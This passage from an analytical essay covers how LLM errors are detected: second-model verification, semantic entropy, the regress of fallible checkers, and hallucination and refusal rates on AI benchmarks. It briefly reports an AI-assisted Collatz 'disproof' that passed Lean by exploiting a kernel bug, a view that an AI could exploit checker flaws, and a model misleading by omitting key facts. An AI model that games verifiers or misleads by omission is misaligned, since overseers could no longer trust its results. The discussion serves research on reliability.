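The first row is evidence that self-criticism now carries some information, although a separate examiner distinguished right from wrong answers better. The examination wasn't clearly better than resampling. With about two extra calls, resampling reported more answers than the stricter version of the examination and got more of them right. The cutoff also isn't stable. Further runs in the appendix, apparently with the same two models, reported answers to only 54.5% of questions, but 93.5% of those answers were right.

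A verifier doesn't always need expertise in the subject. In chemistry, a wrong sign or ratio invalidates the argument, and a verifier can catch it by asking how each step follows from the last. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 16% of GPT-5.4's chemistry answers, and all the accepted answers were correct, though there were only about 15 of them.

The method failed on the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where only 15.2% of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right, compared with about 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it vaguely recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, acceptance was informative again, as 59.0% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. A developer would need graded answers to find out whether a verifier's acceptance was informative.

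### Semantic entropy

The weakest check in this series needs no second opinion. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and measure how much they differ in meaning. A language model or a smaller tool groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The score is the entropy of the groups. In the simpler of two versions, which works about as well, *p* is the share of samples in group *c*:

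$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose five of ten answers about a birthday mean 3 July, three mean 15 June and two mean 1 January. The three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the semantic entropy is 1.03. If we ignored meaning and all ten answers had different wordings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, even if they all gave the same date.

| Ten samples, all worded differently | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
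|---|---|---|
| A birthday: five, three and two answers with different meanings | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| The country whose national music is fado: ten answers meaning Portugal (right) | 2.30 | 0 |
| The capital of Saskatchewan: ten answers meaning Saskatoon (wrong) | 2.30 | 0 |

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 to 0.70 for the best alternatives, which included entropy without grouping answers by meaning, asking the model whether its answer was true, and a probe of its hidden states. Semantic entropy needs no graded answers, unlike the probe, which also got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. But grouping can go wrong. In one example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and so reported uncertainty where there was none.

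Semantic entropy, like other measures of how much a model's own answers vary, misses confident errors such as the one in the last row. Farquhar and colleagues propose it only for detecting errors that change from one sample to the next.

Sedoc and colleagues' data show how much this limit can matter for a newer model. Sonnet's majority answer from eight samples was wrong on 33 of the 198 questions, and on 12 of these all eight samples agreed, so no measure of spread could have flagged them. The stricter examination by Haiku withheld eight of those 12 answers, so a second model can supply information that resampling can't. It also withheld 27 of the 130 unanimous answers that were right. Of the 107 unanimous answers that Haiku didn't withhold, 96.3% were right.

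### The regress objection

Anyone who relies on a fallible checker has to know how far to trust it. A defender of metacognition can therefore argue that external verification only moves the need for calibration to the checker, which must have calibrated confidence or a checker of its own, and so on. This worry is realistic, since the model judges described in the opening section were overconfident. But self-monitoring faces the same regress, because a model's estimate of its own reliability can also be wrong.

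A record of the checker's errors is one way to stop it. Suppose a share π of answers is right, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}.$$

If 60% of answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 87% of the time. This estimate doesn't require the checker to have or report any confidence. But it holds only while new answers resemble the graded ones, and Haiku's collapse on Humanity's Last Exam shows how badly a checker's error rates can shift.

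For some tasks, we can limit how often the checker is wrong. To check the product of two large matrices, we can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes five tests at most about 3% of the time, however persuasive the model that produced it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc extend this reasoning to human checkers who make mistakes. If a person carries out each test correctly 98% of the time, a right product still passes all five about 90% of the time. Adding tests catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

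This works because a wrong product fails many of the possible tests. But if a conference schedule breaks only one of its 20 requirements, checking five at random will miss the conflict 75% of the time. Checking helps even less with an isolated fact. To judge whether Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan, a second model has to know the capital or look it up, so checking is no easier than answering.

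The other reply to the regress depends on checkers erring independently. In the example with a 60% success rate, suppose a second checker has the same error rates as the first. Answers that both accept are right 97% of the time if the two err independently, but the figure stays at 87% if they always err together.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where such a checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, drew the opposite lesson, because the false proof got past nanoda only through a second, unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed in newer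 versions. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had ported that part of the code, so it added no protection against that bug.

Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official kernel checks that proof, which assumes that a standard set theory is consistent. Trust in con-leche therefore rests on an assumption that most mathematicians already make and on the official kernel, which many people are trying to break. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly still exploit flaws in Lean. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has yet to see an AI agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

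Language models are much less independent of one another than two separately written programs. They learn from similar text and tend to succeed on the same questions, so a falsehood common in that text could mislead both the model that writes an answer and the model that examines it. The GPQA results allow a rough test. Under the stricter examination, Haiku let through 13 of Sonnet's 40 wrong answers. If the two models shared their firmest mistakes, Haiku should have let through a larger share of the 12 errors on which Sonnet's samples were unanimous, but it let through four, about a third in both cases. This is mildly encouraging, especially because both models come from Anthropic. But 12 errors are very few, and these questions call for reasoning, where an examiner can find a broken step, whereas a shared false belief about a single fact has no such step to find.

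## Observations of deployed systems and their users

People who use a commercial AI system see the combined behavior of a model, its instructions, its tools and its safety filters. They rarely see token probabilities or hidden states, but they can count how often the system answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counts all three with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

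When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one and gave 0 for declining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when an answer is more likely right than wrong. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones. Across 86 models, average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so memorizing the published questions probably doesn't explain the high scores.

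### Right, wrong and declined

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Fable 5.2's reasoning effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% |
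| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Yona and colleagues cite evidence that longer reasoning often increases hallucination and makes models less willing to abstain. Fable 5.2 shows no sign of this between its high and maximum settings, although rounding could hide a change of about one point.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right:

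$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer in about 57% of the cases where it doesn't have the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate is only 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

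The Gemini models also give far fewer right answers. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can score higher than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy is therefore at most about 65%. Fable 5.2 gives at least 14 more right answers per hundred questions, along with about 10 more wrong ones.

Which result is better depends on how serious an error is. The table compares the scores of Fable 5.2 and a Gemini model under three penalties for a wrong answer, using two possible values for Gemini's accuracy.

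| | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | 43 |
| Gemini, if 65% right | 65% | 1% | 65 | 64 | 61 |
| Gemini, if 50% right | 50% | 2% | 50 | 48 | 44 |

A penalty of 3 suits someone who wants an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Gemini might serve that person better, even if it answers only half the questions correctly. This calculation assumes that the models would behave the same way if they knew about the heavier penalty. Fable 5.2 might decline more often, and the benchmark doesn't show how well it would choose which additional questions to decline.

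### A rate that can rise as a model learns

The hallucination rate can mislead people who compare successive models. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it got wrong or declined, which is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it will still get 10 wrong, and a larger share of its answers will be right. But its hallucination rate will double to 50%, because the denominator will fall from 40 to 20.

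This affects how to read reports that newer models hallucinate more. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, and that it answers more often when it is uncertain. It also reports a 7-point improvement on the benchmark. If that improvement is in the net score, and Opus 4.8 answered half the questions correctly, then correct answers rose from 50% to about 59% of all questions, and wrong answers rose only from 18% to about 20%, despite the 14-point rise in the hallucination rate.

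Claude Fable 5.1 is a clearer case of a model answering more questions without benefit. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. By these figures, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers therefore each rose by 1.8 per hundred questions, which left the net score (right minus wrong) unchanged. Fable 5.1 may have started answering questions it had an even chance of getting right, or it may have learned some new facts while guessing more carelessly elsewhere.

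Fable 5.2's much higher accuracy was measured on the revised set of questions, and most models score lower on that set than on the old one. The improvement over Fable 5.1 is therefore probably real, but the two sets of results don't show how large it is.

### Behavior and awareness of error

These counts put a limit on how well a model's decisions to answer separate its right answers from its wrong ones. We can treat the decision as a confidence score with two levels, high when the model answers and low when it declines. In the most favorable case, the model would have got every declined question wrong. The AUROC of its decisions is then

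$$1 - \frac{H}{2}.$$

The ceiling is about 0.71 for Fable 5.2 and 0.64 for Fable 5.1. If either model declined any questions it would have answered correctly, its true figure is lower. A low hallucination rate gives a high ceiling, which is 0.98 for the Gemini models. A high ceiling is weak evidence of self-knowledge, though, because a system that declined every question would have a ceiling of 1.0. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models.

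To find the true figure, testers would have to make each model answer the questions it had declined. If Fable 5.2 got nearly all of them wrong, it would mostly be declining questions it can't answer. If it got about 87% of them right, as it does when it chooses to answer, its decisions to decline would be no better than random. Kumaran and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having GPT-4o answer first and then letting it abstain. Even a forced test would measure only the model's behavior. Its internal confidence might be more informative than its decisions, and if so, an external layer with access to that confidence could better choose when to answer.

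The benchmark also has no category for hedged answers. A model that says "possibly 1962" can get the same mark as one that says "1962", so the results don't measure developers' progress towards the faithful hedging that Yona and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis tests how models communicate in a separate benchmark, but it rates 30 personality traits without regard to correctness.

Accuracy on hard questions doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but that figure doesn't show how confident the model was in the answers it got wrong.

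A system can also mislead by leaving out key facts. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on the SWE-Atlas-QnA test because it was more likely to do this. A reader who sees only accurate statements may have no reason to suspect that something is missing.

### One product, several models

A commercial product's answers don't always come from the model it is named after. Fable 5's safeguards refused some questions in sensitive fields, and testers could have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, so the record score listed for Fable 5 was partly based on Opus 4.8's answers.

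The effect can be much larger in a single field. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 by Vals AI, another company that evaluates models. With the fallback on, Fable 5 got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell to 55.56% and 94th place. So on about 38% of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 supplied the right answer. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the same change lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

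The fallback is an external layer that decides which model should answer. It triggers when the subject is sensitive, not when the answer is uncertain, which makes refusals hard to interpret. If a tester switched the fallback off and counted each refusal as a question not attempted, a cautious safety filter could lower the product's hallucination rate without the model getting any better at recognizing its errors.

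According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. Running both on the same questions, without a fallback, would show how many of Fable's refusals come from its safeguards.

Tools make it harder to tell how much a model itself has improved. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. We can't credit the whole 21-point difference to a better model, because the testers differed and the tools may have supplied some of the answers. To measure how much search contributed, a developer would have to run the same version on the same questions with and without it. Even then, fewer errors would show that the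 product had become more accurate, but the model might be no better at noticing its remaining errors.

Testers also influence products by deciding what to reward. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request that widely followed rankings stop rewarding guesses. But if the 5% is awarded in proportion to 100% minus the hallucination rate, a Gemini model with 65% accuracy would earn about 11.3 of the 15 points under these weights and Fable 5.2 about 10.0, even though Fable has the higher net score.

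### Errors in longer work

People often want a finished document, such as a legal memo, and one invented fact can make it useless. Artificial Analysis now grades legal work on this basis, using 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas from the legal AI company Harvey. Three judges mark each document against a list of criteria, and the test also compares it with the source documents. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit.

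Requiring a legal memo to contain no errors is a demanding standard. If a memo makes 50 material claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, it has only a 61% chance of being free of them. A lawyer could use confidence estimates for each claim to decide which ones to check, whether the estimates came from the model or from software that compared the memo with its sources.

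The comparison can't catch errors in the sources, such as an out-of-date contract. The result also wouldn't show whether an agent avoided inventing facts by noticing its own doubts or by following an instruction to check every claim.

### From expressed confidence to reliance

A confidence score improves a user's decisions only if the user understands it and acts on it. Steyvers and Peters point out that groups of people combine their knowledge partly by hearing how sure each member is. They want language models to express uncertainty so that people can likewise judge when to rely on them.

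Much of the useful information about whether an answer is right never reaches the user. In one of Steyvers and Peters' examples, GPT-3.5's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, but someone reading only the answers wouldn't see those probabilities. In their other example, a version of GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned to state its confidence on trivia questions reached 0.83. This shows that training can put a fairly informative signal into words the user can read. The two examples use different models and questions, so they don't show that stated confidence is better than token probabilities.

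Interpreting words of uncertainty may not be the main difficulty for language models. Steyvers and Peters cite research from 2024 in which modern models translated phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" into numbers much as people do on average. A model can do this and still use "likely" for answers whose chance of being correct doesn't match the word. In Liu and Cohan's experiments, for example, the confidence behind a given hedge changed from one set of questions to another. Individual readers may also interpret the same word differently. If one takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, the same answer could lead them to opposite decisions.

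Numbers avoid that ambiguity, but readers also need to know what a number is for. Steyvers and Peters note that people's apparent overconfidence or underconfidence can best serve their goals, for example when confident errors are especially harmful. A medical product might likewise understate its confidence to encourage people to seek a second opinion. Its "60%" would then be meant to encourage caution, and a user who read it as a success rate would misunderstand it.

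The test of any of these displays is which answers people accept and reject. In the invented example below, a system gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

| What users see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of confidence | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| The same warning on every answer | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Confidence that varies with the answer | 68 | 10 | 87% |

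The uniform warning makes people more skeptical, but they reject right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the answers they accept are no more reliable than before. Only the varying signal helps them choose which answers to accept. A survey might still record the added skepticism from the uniform warning as better-calibrated trust.

An external system could show a confidence estimate as a label beside the answer, or the model could write one into the answer. These might affect users differently even if the numbers are the same. People might trust a label more because it seems impartial, or overlook it because the answer is fluent and the label is small. Researchers could test whether the stated source matters by showing two groups the same answers with the same percentages, telling one group that the model estimated them and the other that they came from records of similar answers. Any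 difference in how often the groups accepted right and wrong answers would be due to what they were told about the source.

The experiment would also need cases where the label and the text conflict. For example, a system might state flatly that Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan, next to a label giving such answers a 60% chance of being right. If readers follow the tone of the sentence, a well-calibrated label won't protect them, and the system will have to change the model's wording too. If they follow the label, the model's overconfidence will do less harm.
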